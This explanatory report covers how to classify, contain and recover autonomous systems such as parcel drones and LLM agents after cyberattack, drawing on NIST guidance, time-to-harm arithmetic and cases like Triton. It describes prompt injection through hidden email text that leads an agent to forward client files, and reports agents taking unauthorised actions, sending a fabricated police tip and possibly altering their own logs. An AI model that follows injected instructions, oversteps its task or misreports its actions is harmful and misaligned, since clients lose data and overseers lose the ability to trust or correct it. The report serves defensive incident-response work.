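# Recovering autonomous systems from cyberattack: classifying the threat, making emergency changes and supervising the response

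## What recovery means when the system acts on its own

In computer security, recovery means returning a system to normal service after an attack. The usual methods were developed for office computers and servers, which mostly store information and do little until somebody uses them. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and software agents, which are programs built on a language model that act by calling tools (a mail client, a payment service) with credentials that someone has given them. An attacker who takes over such a system, or merely misleads it, gains control of its actions as well as access to its data, and those actions continue while people are still working out what is wrong.

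### Two running examples

Two invented examples are a company that flies 30 parcel drones over a city and a small accounting firm whose software agent has access to a shared mailbox and a code repository.

An attacker transmits false satellite-navigation signals at one of the drones. Its autopilot computes a wrong position and steers to correct an error that does not exist, which takes the drone off its route towards a tower crane. The supervisor's map shows nothing unusual because it draws the position that the drone reports. A responder would first isolate an infected laptop by pulling its network cable or switching it off. But cutting the drone's radio link would leave it flying on false data with nobody able to command it. Cutting its power at 60 metres would drop it on whatever is underneath in about 3.5 seconds, at roughly 120 kilometres an hour ignoring air resistance. Restoring a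 backup would not help either, because the attacker never touched the software and a clean copy of the autopilot would follow the same false signals.

At the accounting firm, an outsider sends an email with instructions hidden in its text. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the language model follows instructions it finds in the material it reads. The agent starts forwarding client files to an outside address and adds a line to one of the scripts in the firm's repository. Switching off an employee's computer does not stop the agent if it runs on a provider's servers, and its credentials may work from anywhere. The firm cannot unsend the emails. If it restores the agent from last night's backup and reconnects it, the agent opens the mailbox, finds the same message and may well follow the instructions again.

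ExecutiveGov reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that isolating one host may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can reach several tools and connected services. Stopping the drone is also dangerous in itself, which is mostly not the case for the agent.

### The incident lifecycle

NIST also publishes the standard American guidance on handling cyberattacks. According to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), it has issued documents on the subject since 1991, and under the number SP 800-61 since 2004. NIST (2025) announced the final text of the current edition, SP 800-61r3, on 3 April 2025.

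The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that this suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and a separate team could usually finish the job within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they spread the work over the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for organising security. Under Govern, Identify and Protect, an organisation sets policy, learns its risks and puts safeguards in place before an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons go back into all six functions as soon as anyone learns them, without waiting for the incident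 to end.

Recovering an autonomous system involves four steps that this lifecycle places as follows.

Threat classification means deciding from incomplete evidence what kind of incident is under way, which part of the system it affects and how soon it will cause harm. It falls under both Detect and Respond. Under Detect, analysts estimate the scope and impact of a suspicious event and declare an incident once the event meets criteria set in advance (DE.AE-04 and DE.AE-08). Under Respond, they check the incident report, judge how severe and urgent the incident is, sort it by type and give it a priority (RS.MA-02 and RS.MA-03). Nelson and colleagues call evaluating risk and setting priorities perhaps the most critical decision points in the process.

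Containment belongs to Respond (RS.MI-01). It stops the harm from growing before anyone has removed the cause. The entry suggests that organisations consider letting their security tools carry out some containment automatically and letting outside providers act on their behalf against certain attacks. It recommends that human responders keep the power to choose containment actions themselves.

An emergency change is a change to a live system with shortened testing and approval, because delay would do more harm. It has no separate entry under Respond or Recover, but it appears in a note on mitigation, where Nelson and colleagues sort measures by how long they may stay in place. An emergency workaround must be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks, while a permanent solution can stay. The ordinary rules for changing a live system fall under configuration management (PR.PS-01),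 which is part of Protect. So if the drone company has to push new navigation software to 30 aircraft this afternoon, it is working across two functions. It will also need its own procedure, because Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out detailed procedures, which change too often and vary too much for a fixed document.

The Recover function covers return to service. Staff check backups for tampering before using them (RC.RP-03). They then check the restored system for signs of compromise and fix the root cause before putting the system back into production (RC.RP-05). Fixing the root cause is the hard part for the accounting firm, because the cause is partly an email and partly the way language models treat text.

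In an abstract published by NIST (2026) for the May workshop, Robert Saul, who manages the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. He was describing the four phases of the superseded edition, which many practitioners still use. His claim seems too strong for the order of the steps, which works well enough in both examples, but timing is a problem. Nelson and colleagues list an incident's "time-critical nature" among the grounds for its priority, but in that entry they leave each organisation to work out how much time there is.

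### Time to harm and the time budget

Time to harm is the time from the start of an attack until damage that cannot be undone, if nobody intervenes. A response prevents that damage only if all its stages fit inside this time:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{notify}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Detection runs from the start of the attack until an instrument or person registers that something is wrong. Notification is the time until the alert reaches someone who can deal with it. Understanding is the time that person needs to learn enough about the incident to act on it. Decision is the time needed to choose a response and get any required approval. Action lasts until the response has taken effect, which for a moving machine is later than when somebody presses the button.

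The numbers below are invented only to show the arithmetic. The drone flies at 15 metres a second and the crane stands 900 metres away along the false route, so the drone's time to harm is 60 seconds. The agent sends its first client file one minute after it opens the malicious email. Each case appears twice, once with people taking every step and once with a pre-authorised action. The system's owner has approved such an action in advance, so a machine or junior staff may take it immediately.

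| Stage | Drone: supervisor decides | Drone: pre-authorised hover | Agent: staff decide | Agent: pre-authorised block on sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 s | 10 s | 4 min | 4 min |
| Notification | 5 s | 0 | 3 min | 0 |
| Understanding | 40 s | 0 | 15 min | 0 |
| Decision | 20 s | 0 | 10 min | 0 |
| Action | 10 s | 10 s | 2 min | 1 min |
| **Total** | **85 s** | **20 s** | **34 min** | **5 min** |
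| **Time to harm** | **60 s** | **60 s** | **1 min** | **1 min** |

Even a supervisor who responds quickly and makes no mistakes is 25 seconds too late. The drone survives only if its own computer compares the satellite position with what its camera and motion sensors indicate and, if they disagree for 10 seconds, stops and hovers using the camera and motion sensors. By then it has used 20 of its 60 seconds. The zeros in that column are a little misleading, because somebody still had to understand the problem and decide what to do, but did so months earlier.

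Hovering only extends the deadline from 60 seconds to the nine minutes of battery left, which is plenty for one drone. If the false signals cover the whole district and all 30 drones stop at once, a single supervisor who needs a minute for each drone, and must leave a minute for the last descent, can land only eight in time. Understanding and decision are the stages that take longer as the fleet grows.

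The response to the agent is too slow in both columns. If the agent sends six messages a minute from the first minute on, 198 have left by the time staff revoke its access at minute 34. The automatic block cuts that to 24, which is still a breach. The firm can't plausibly get the total response time under one minute here, so it has to lengthen the time to harm instead. If the mail server holds every message from the agent to an unfamiliar address for ten minutes, time to harm rises to 11 minutes. The automatic block at minute 5 then comes in time, and staff can delete the held messages. The staff-only response still fails, with 138 messages sent before staff revoke access.

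The change to the script is easy to reverse until the firm's build system publishes it, at minute 40 in this example, and the 34-minute response finishes six minutes before then. One incident can thus have several times to harm, and a responder who starts with the repository because code looks more serious than email is handling the less urgent problem first.

Detection also involves a trade-off that the table does not show. Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may become more obvious later in an attack, when its impact may be much larger. Waiting for certainty uses up the time available, but acting early means acting on some false alarms. For the drone, a false alarm only delays a parcel. Automatically blocking an agent that handles a hospital's urgent referrals could do much more harm. Saul (2026) advised the same workshop to settle this in advance, with a decision tree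 that covers what a team can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. In his experience, teams respond well because they did this work earlier, not because they are faster. The tree should also cover who has the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues note that shutting down a critical service may be a decision for an organisation's leadership, and the minutes spent finding an executive count towards the total response time.

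The same tension affects evidence gathering. Responders sometimes let an intruder continue inside a monitored environment to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can be dangerous. When a drone is heading for a crane, responders cannot delay to gather evidence.

Real delays can be far longer than the invented ones. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (December 2026) collects several from incidents in which AI companies' own agents acted without authorisation during training or evaluation. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to detect it. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, and it picks striking cases. These delays can't be treated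 as averages, but they show that detection or notification alone can take months.

### Where guidance for AI stands

SP 800-61r3 is for anyone who prepares for or responds to cyber incidents in most organisations, whatever their sector or size. NIST wrote it under its duty to set guidelines for federal systems, and private organisations may choose to use it. The AI-specific documents have narrower audiences, and none is binding on an operator like the drone company or the accounting firm.

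In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence, issued an AI playbook through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. The playbook is a voluntary guide for companies that develop, provide or use AI on how to share information about incidents.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is advice from an industry body, approved by the coalition's governing board. Its cover is dated 27 October 2025, but the approval line inside gives 2026, apparently by mistake. It is written for security leaders, engineers, incident responders, compliance staff and project managers, and lists the parts each group should read. Its quick-start table follows the six functions of NIST SP 800-61r3, while its detailed workflow keeps the four older phases. NIST accepts either model,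 since Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever suits them best.

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA described the audience as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, in particular unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Commentators at the National Law Review expect the practices, though voluntary, to become the benchmark for judging whether an AI developer or deployer acted reasonably. The Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that the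 document does not address the outside organisations hit in this year's incidents, because they were not training or evaluating an agent at the time. This report's two running examples do not fit the practices well either, because both begin with an outside attacker.

The title of that document uses the term "super intelligence", as do other recent federal papers. An executive order now directs agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

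In November 2026 NIST followed with Internal Report 8621, a summary of the May workshop, which had drawn more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. Several of its findings bear on the time budget. Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss a prompt injection or an agent's unauthorised action, ExecutiveGov reports, which lengthens the time to detect an incident. AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators struggle to reproduce an incident, and vendors may hold the records they need. Both problems lengthen the time to understand what happened. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST concludes that conventional lifecycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied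 to AI. These findings are the judgements of experienced participants, and the press accounts mention no measured response times behind them.

According to the report, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. This division goes back to the workshop, where *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separated incidents in which AI is attacked from those in which it is the source of the harm. The drone and the accounting agent would come under Part A. Related guidance would cover autonomous agents, models, training data and the supply chain, and NIST may revise its publications on logging and on sharing threat information. It also plans a standing community of interest and a task group on monitoring and containing agents.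 The road map gives no deadlines for these plans.

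## Classifying the threat in the first minutes

Whoever receives the alarm needs to find out whether the cause is an attack, a fault, or the system's own departure from its task, which part has gone wrong, whether the problem is spreading, and how long there is before it causes harm. A full explanation can wait, because at this stage the answers are needed only to choose a response.

Time to harm comes last because nobody can estimate it well without knowing which part is compromised and how far the attack has spread. But it also limits how long a responder can spend on everything else, so the responder needs a rough guess as soon as the alarm sounds. With 60 seconds left, the drone's supervisor will have time only for that guess and must rely on the pre-authorised hover. At the accounting firm, somebody has time to investigate if the mail server holds outgoing messages.

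### The four questions

An attack usually leaves traces that a broken part would not. For example, the satellite positions of several drones may shift in the same direction at the same moment, someone may log in from an address the firm has never seen, or an email may contain instructions in white text on a white background. A fault tends to stay with one unit, and an engineer can often reproduce it on a bench, though a bad software update also affects every drone at once. The evidence for a departure is a complete record of what the agent read before it acted, containing no request for the action.

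If one drone in a fleet of 30 has a fault, it goes to the workshop and the other 29 keep flying. After an attack, the other drones need checking before they continue, and the responder has to expect somebody to react to the response. After a departure, other agents built on the same model become suspect even if their mailboxes contain nothing malicious. For this reason, according to the National Law Review's summary, the federal practices of October 2026 advise operators to pause and investigate similar agents.

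The part that has gone wrong determines what the responder should switch off, isolate or replace.

| Part | Evidence that settles it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its readings disagree with the other sensors, while the software matches the signed release | Stop steering by that sensor |
| Link | The drone logged commands that the control station never sent | Switch to a second link, or let the drone fly its stored lost-link routine |
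| Software | The running code differs from the signed release | Bring the system to a safe state, then reinstall |
| Model | The installed weights differ from the approved copy | Go back to the approved version |
| Data or memory | A message, document or stored note asks for the action | Quarantine the item and clear the memory before the agent runs again |
| Credentials | The mail server recorded actions that are missing from the agent's own log | Revoke the credentials at their issuer |

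Stolen credentials are easy to overlook. If the agent's log and the mail server both show the forwarded files, the agent sent them. If only the mail server shows them, somebody else is probably using the agent's credentials, and switching off the agent won't stop them. The agent may also have tampered with its own log. The firm should revoke the credentials in either case. TechRadar's contributor advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and to rely on the log of the system that received the action.

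The model is the hardest part to rule out as the cause. Matching weights show that nobody swapped the file, but the supplier may have shipped it with a hidden flaw. Replaying the incident may not help, because outputs vary between runs. When two sensors disagree, the drone must work out which one is right, and that diagnosis belongs with the work of bringing the machine to a safe state.

The responder checks whether the trouble is spreading by looking for the same symptom elsewhere, such as the same drift on other drones, the same email in other mailboxes or the same credential in use from a second address. If only drones over the harbour show the drift, the company can hold those and reroute the rest. Staff who can't see how far an incident reaches tend to stop everything. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that poor visibility into an AI system may lead to "excessive system-wide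 suspension".

The operator can estimate the time to harm from things they can look up, such as distance and speed, remaining battery, or the hour at which the build system publishes new code. A related measure is the number of minutes a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it, which Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) calls "attack surface minutes". The article also notes that agents act in milliseconds. If diagnosis will take longer than the time to harm, the responder has to act on what is already known.

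### Triton: an attack taken for a fault

In 2017 a petrochemical plant apparently got the question of attack or fault wrong, for reasons that probably looked sound at the time.

Triton is malware written for Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which automatically shut down an industrial process if conditions become dangerous. E&E News identified the target as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. On a Saturday in June 2017, a Triconex unit took part of the complex offline for no apparent reason. Specialists examined the unit and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. It happened again in August, on the 4th according to E&E News and on the 7th according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). This time engineers looked beyond the controllers and noticed unusual traffic from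 the office network to the plant's workstations. Investigators then found the malware, which had reached at least six controllers.

Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said at a conference in January 2019 that Schneider had blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical failure. He said the intruders gained two more months and ran their programs several times. Schneider disputes its part in this. It told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory, that the loss of power had cleared their memory, and that its tests found no fault. The accounts also differ on whether Schneider's people went to the plant in June, but in both, nobody recognised an attack.

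A later criminal case supports the view that the attackers caused the June shutdown. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the malware caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. They say the hacking took place between May and September 2017, which covers both shutdowns. An indictment is only an allegation. Gutmanis is also the main source for the "mechanical failure" label.

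The laboratory found that the part worked, which left the shutdown unexplained. With no broken part and no dangerous condition in the plant, few innocent explanations remained, so the result ought to have made an attack look more likely. Removing the processors was a sensible way to deal with a fault, but it had erased the evidence of an attack. The device may not have been the best place to look anyway, since Gutmanis listed remote-desktop sessions from the office network and traffic from a password-stealing tool, which the company's antivirus software had flagged. The attackers were discovered partly through their own mistake. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that, in the August shutdown, the controller stopped the process safely when a check of its code failed.

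The engineer Joe Weiss argues in Control Global's *How can you do incident response if you can't recognize an incident?* (2023) that plant engineers get no training in recognising cyber incidents. He cites a Canadian playbook that requires companies to declare a cyber incident before they classify it but doesn't explain how to recognise one. His count of more than 17 million control-system incidents comes from his own database and uses a definition that includes accidents, so it doesn't measure how common attacks are. Still, his complaint about training seems fair. If a mechanic at the drone company finds no fault in the receiver of an aircraft that strayed off its route, they should pass the case to security and leave the repair ticket open.

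### Detecting a false sensor reading

For a machine that moves, the alarm often starts with a residual, the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the system predicts. For example, a drone's computer can use the aircraft's speed and heading to predict its position one second ahead. If the satellite receiver then reports a position 1.5 metres from the predicted one, the residual is 1.5 metres.

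One large residual means little, because gusts and reflections from buildings produce them all the time. A detector therefore adds them up:

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\ S(t-1) + |r(t)| - b\bigr)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the residual at second $t$, and $b$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The cumulative sum $S$ starts at zero, grows when the residual exceeds the allowance, shrinks when it doesn't, and never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a threshold. Factories use the same test to detect when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

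With an allowance of 0.5 metres and a threshold of 5 metres, a steady residual of 1.5 metres adds 1 metre to the sum every second, so the alarm comes after 5 seconds. A steady residual of 0.4 metres is smaller than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm never comes. For any steady residual above the allowance, the delay in seconds is the threshold divided by $|r| - b$, rounded up. The table shows what happens when the company changes the settings.

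| Steady residual | Allowance 0.5 m, threshold 5 m | Allowance 0.5 m, threshold 10 m | Allowance 0.8 m, threshold 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | never | never | never |
| 0.7 m | 25 s | 50 s | never |
| 1.0 m | 10 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| 1.5 m | 5 s | 10 s | 8 s |

Suppose that gusty weather produces residuals of 0.7 metres when there is no attack. With the original settings, any gusty spell of 25 seconds causes a false alarm. Doubling the threshold prevents most of these alarms, since few gusts last 50 seconds, but it also doubles the time taken to detect a real attack. Raising the allowance to 0.8 metres stops the gust alarms completely and delays detection of the 1.5-metre attack by only three seconds. However, it also lets an attacker who knows the setting cause larger errors without triggering an alarm.

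The damage a slow attack can do depends on how the computer predicts the drone's position. If each prediction starts from the last reported position, a false signal can shift that position by 0.4 metres every second while the residual stays at 0.4. After a minute the drone is 24 metres off course and the detector has registered nothing. If the computer instead starts from a trusted position recorded before the attack and tracks the flight with motion sensors alone, the residuals grow to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 metres and so on, and the sum passes 5 metres in the sixth second. But motion sensors drift too, so this prediction gets worse the longer it runs and soon causes false alarms. A designer can run both versions side by side, or correct the drift with a camera.

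With any of these settings, the detector's alarm means only that the sensor reading differs from the model's prediction. A cracked antenna would set it off just as an attacker would, so the alarm alone cannot classify the threat.

The firm can't predict a software agent's behavior from laws of motion, but it can count something, such as messages to unfamiliar addresses per hour, and apply the same sum to the excess over the usual number. It first has to learn what is usual. AWS and SANS Institute specialists, in guidance covered by Help Net Security, advise companies to start with their riskiest agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning any detection rules. Meanwhile, those agents run more or less unwatched. Tools built to model human users are a poor substitute because they may flag an AI coding tool's ordinary activity as abnormal. An agent that leaks one client file a day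 would also probably stay under any threshold that kept false alarms manageable for a busy firm.

### Acting before the diagnosis is complete

A responder with an alarm and half a diagnosis can wait or stop the system. Waiting is expensive if the attack is real, and stopping is expensive if it isn't. A simple comparison of expected costs says to contain now if

$$p \cdot h \cdot D > (1-p) \cdot c$$

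where $p$ is the probability of an attack, $h$ the harm per minute while it continues, $D$ the number of minutes diagnosis still needs, and $c$ the cost of a needless stop.

With invented figures in dollars, let $p$ be 0.2, $h$ 5,000, $D$ 10 and $c$ 8,000. The left side comes to 10,000 and the right side to 6,400, so the responder should stop the system even though there is probably no attack. If $p$ falls to 0.1, the left side is 5,000 and the right side 7,200, and it is better to go on diagnosing. The answer flips at

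$$p^* = \frac{c}{c + hD} = \frac{8{,}000}{58{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

Faster diagnosis, like a lower probability, favors waiting. With $p$ back at 0.2, waiting is the better choice if the team can finish the diagnosis in less than 6.4 minutes.

The formula leaves out the cost of the stop when the attack is real, on the assumption that the firm would have had to stop anyway. If the stop costs 8,000 in either case, the responder should compare 10,000 with the full 8,000. Containment is still the better choice, but the tipping point rises to 0.16. The formula also assumes that containment works at once and that harm builds up evenly. The second assumption is wrong for the drone, which does no damage for 60 seconds and then hits a crane. If the harm would occur before the diagnosis is finished, the responder should replace $h \cdot D$ with the whole loss.

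A more serious problem is that $p$ covers only attacks. An agent that forwards client files on its own initiative does the same damage per minute as one that follows a stranger's instructions. When $p$ is used to decide whether to stop an agent, it should be the probability that harm will continue if nobody intervenes, whatever the cause.

The right value for $p$ is also hard to know. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Using that as a base rate makes $p$ 0.05, and waiting is then the better choice under the formula (2,500 against 7,600). But the unintentional causes she lists include discrimination, opaqueness and user error, few of which would set off a position alarm on a drone, and the data end before agents with credentials were common. The company's own record of what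 caused past alarms is a better guide.

The responder has more influence over $c$, because it depends on which stop they choose. Switching off the agent for the afternoon may well cost the accounting firm 8,000 dollars. Holding its outgoing mail for ten minutes might cost 50, which would put the tipping point at a probability of about 0.1%. When a cheap, partial measure is available, the responder doesn't need to be confident that there is an attack before using it. Making the drone hover and cutting its power differ so much in cost that a single figure for "containment" makes no sense.

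Brennen says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, so she wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Over those weeks, the harm from stopping the system grows, as does the harm from letting it run, and the operator has to decide which reduced service it can keep running. Nobody will work this out while an alarm is sounding, so the operator should do the calculations beforehand and put the results in the decision tree that Saul recommended to the NIST workshop. The calculations only make the operator's assumptions explicit, and they are no better than the estimates used in them.

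### Three classification schemes

A shared label helps the responder hand the incident on to others. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to confirm during triage that they have a security incident, sort it into one of five domains (data, model, deployment, infrastructure, user interaction) and identify the components involved. NIST's AI 100-2 E2025, a March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies attacks mainly by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. ATLAS, a catalogue from the research organisation MITRE, groups techniques by the stage of an attack in which they are used, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out.

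| | Coalition for Secure AI | NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Data (integrity violation) | No clear place if the autopilot uses no learned model | No clear place if the autopilot uses no learned model |
| Hidden instructions in an email | Deployment (indirect prompt injection) | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, then theft of data |
| Agent acts on its own initiative | Deployment ("rogue agentic AI") | Not an attack, so not covered | Not an attack, so not covered |

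The Coalition's scheme is the broadest, but its categories overlap, so two analysts could easily classify the same incident differently. Tampering with a driverless car's sensor data counts as a data incident, while putting tape on a speed sign so that the car misreads it counts as a model incident, although both feed the car false information. The scheme's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks", but this would be a prompt injection if an attacker had planted the instruction. The same document's executive summary also gives a different list, with headings for performance failures, security vulnerabilities, bias and misuse.

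In the first minutes, the five domains mostly help responders decide whom to call. The NIST taxonomy is more useful once they ask what the attacker is after, and ATLAS when they ask what the attacker may try next. Nelson's workshop slides sort events by the role the AI played, for example as a victim or as a deceiver that makes an attacker's phishing more convincing. None of these schemes measures spread or time to harm, so their labels can't set the priority. For example, an "integrity violation" leaves 60 seconds before harm in the drone's case but might leave a month in another system's.

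### Control incidents and the instructed agent

The October 2026 practices distinguish more sharply between an attack and an agent's departure from its instructions. The National Law Review reports that significant uninstructed actions count as a control incident only if they compromise the limits the operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. A control incident is also an ordinary cybersecurity incident when the agent breaks into somebody else's computers. The examples also include unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

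Actions count as instructed if they result from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model, because an adversary is behind them. The accounting firm therefore has no control incident, even though its agent forwarded client files against the firm's wishes. It would have one if the agent had sent the same files to the same address because it decided this was a good way to back them up.

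TechRadar's contributor calls this definition a blind spot. Companies that deploy agents also have to deal with injected instructions, and if an agent breaks into another company's servers, that company sees an intrusion whatever the cause. He adds that the monitoring practice lists the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

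His point about accounts and tokens is convincing, and so is his complaint that the practices leave outside victims without guidance. The objection to the definition is weaker, because injection and departure need different repairs. The firm can restrict what its agent reads from strangers, but this does nothing about an agent that oversteps without receiving any malicious messages. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* makes a similar argument about three sets of agent incidents disclosed in July and August 2026. The three sets seem to have come from different control failures, and treating them as one kind would lead to the wrong remedy. A firm hit by prompt injection can also use the ordinary guidance on cyberattacks, though that guidance still has little on agents.

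Responders may not be able to tell the two apart in time. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which says the distinction is hard to apply because the agent's intent is usually unknown during the incident. The investigator has an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. The difficulty is real, although BeyondTrust sells identity-management tools and so has a reason to stress identity. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that an account may have permission to use a tool even though the task doesn't authorise every use of it, so an action can pass a permission check and still go beyond the task.

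One answer also takes much longer to establish than the other. If somebody searches the mailbox and finds the hidden text, the firm knows within minutes that the agent probably followed instructions. To show that nobody instructed it, investigators must go through everything the agent read, including notes it stored weeks ago, and then rule out a backdoor in the model, which they can't do from the incident logs. That takes far longer than the 15 minutes the firm has budgeted for understanding what happened.

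Base rates don't help much either. According to Lebanon24, one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Eurasia Review reports that the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, after deliberately allowing internet access and disabling some safeguards. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, but the second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, and an accounting firm can't tell where between them its own agent falls.

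Even investigators with time and access may not be able to fully explain what happened. Mondaq reports that the Institute, which ran those tests, could not yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the 59 agent incidents in a ledger kept by the vendor Manifold Security. Some companies may know more than they publish, so that figure doesn't show how often they found the cause.

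Whether the cause is an injected instruction or a departure, the accounting firm should first hold the agent's outgoing mail and revoke its credentials. It should then look for other people who received the same email if the cause was an injected instruction, or for other agents on the same model if it was a departure. If the firm doesn't know the cause, it should look for both.

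## Bringing a moving machine to a safe state

After the parcel drone's computer rejects the false satellite signal, the drone is still in the air and has three options. It can stop by hovering or landing, continue in a reduced mode (for example, flying slowly and using only the sensors that still agree with each other), or complete the delivery. Which option is safest depends on where the drone is. If it is ten metres above the customer's garden, completing the delivery is the quickest way down. If it is above a motorway, landing immediately could kill somebody, so it should move to one side first.

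*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 papers, defines recovery as getting the machine to meet a target condition that the designer sets for its position and speed. In the survey's example, a car drives on a stretch of road 200 metres long and 20 metres wide, and the target is any point on the one-metre strip along the edge, at a speed of zero. A car that stops in its lane doesn't meet this condition. No car could meet it on a bridge without a shoulder, so the designer needs another condition for bridges, such as driving slowly to the far end.

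Many drones land when something fails. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that landing after an attack may put the drone on dangerous ground or in the attacker's hands. Sometimes the attacker's aim is to make the drone land. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* that Iran claims to have forced down an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with a cyberattack.

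Engineers have several methods for bringing a machine to a safe state. These serve different purposes, so a drone may need more than one.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A well-tested simple controller and a reliable trigger | A switch to the simple controller | The trigger relies on the false sensor |
| Restart from protected memory | A clean copy of the software and time to reboot | Clean running software | The cause lies outside the software |
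| Checkpoints | Records from before the attack and the commands sent since | An estimate of the present position and speed | The records already contain false readings |
| Linear programming or linear quadratic regulator | That estimate, a model of the machine and a target | A series of commands | The model or the target is wrong |
| Learned recovery | Recorded trips for training | Commands from a trained model | Several sensors are false at once |

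### A simple controller and a clean restart

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers have tested thoroughly. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller if the complex one is about to do something unsafe. Engineers first used this arrangement to try out new control software on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

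The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still save the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from that point on, allowing for its inertia. The module also needs a margin for how far the machine can move between two checks. Suppose the parcel drone flies at 15 metres a second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the drone covers another 1.5 metres between checks, so the module must switch while the crane is still at least 39 metres away.

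The simple controller can be as basic as a single fixed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, rolls the aircraft and pulls up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A more capable controller is hard to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

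None of this protects the parcel drone if the decision module gets its position from the satellite receiver. False signals make the crane always appear more than 39 metres away, so the module never switches to the simple controller. *S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to malware in the complex controller. Its decision module monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the machine's, and an earlier variant moves the module and the simple controller to a separate chip. But false satellite signals don't change the software, so the residual detector has to trigger the switch.

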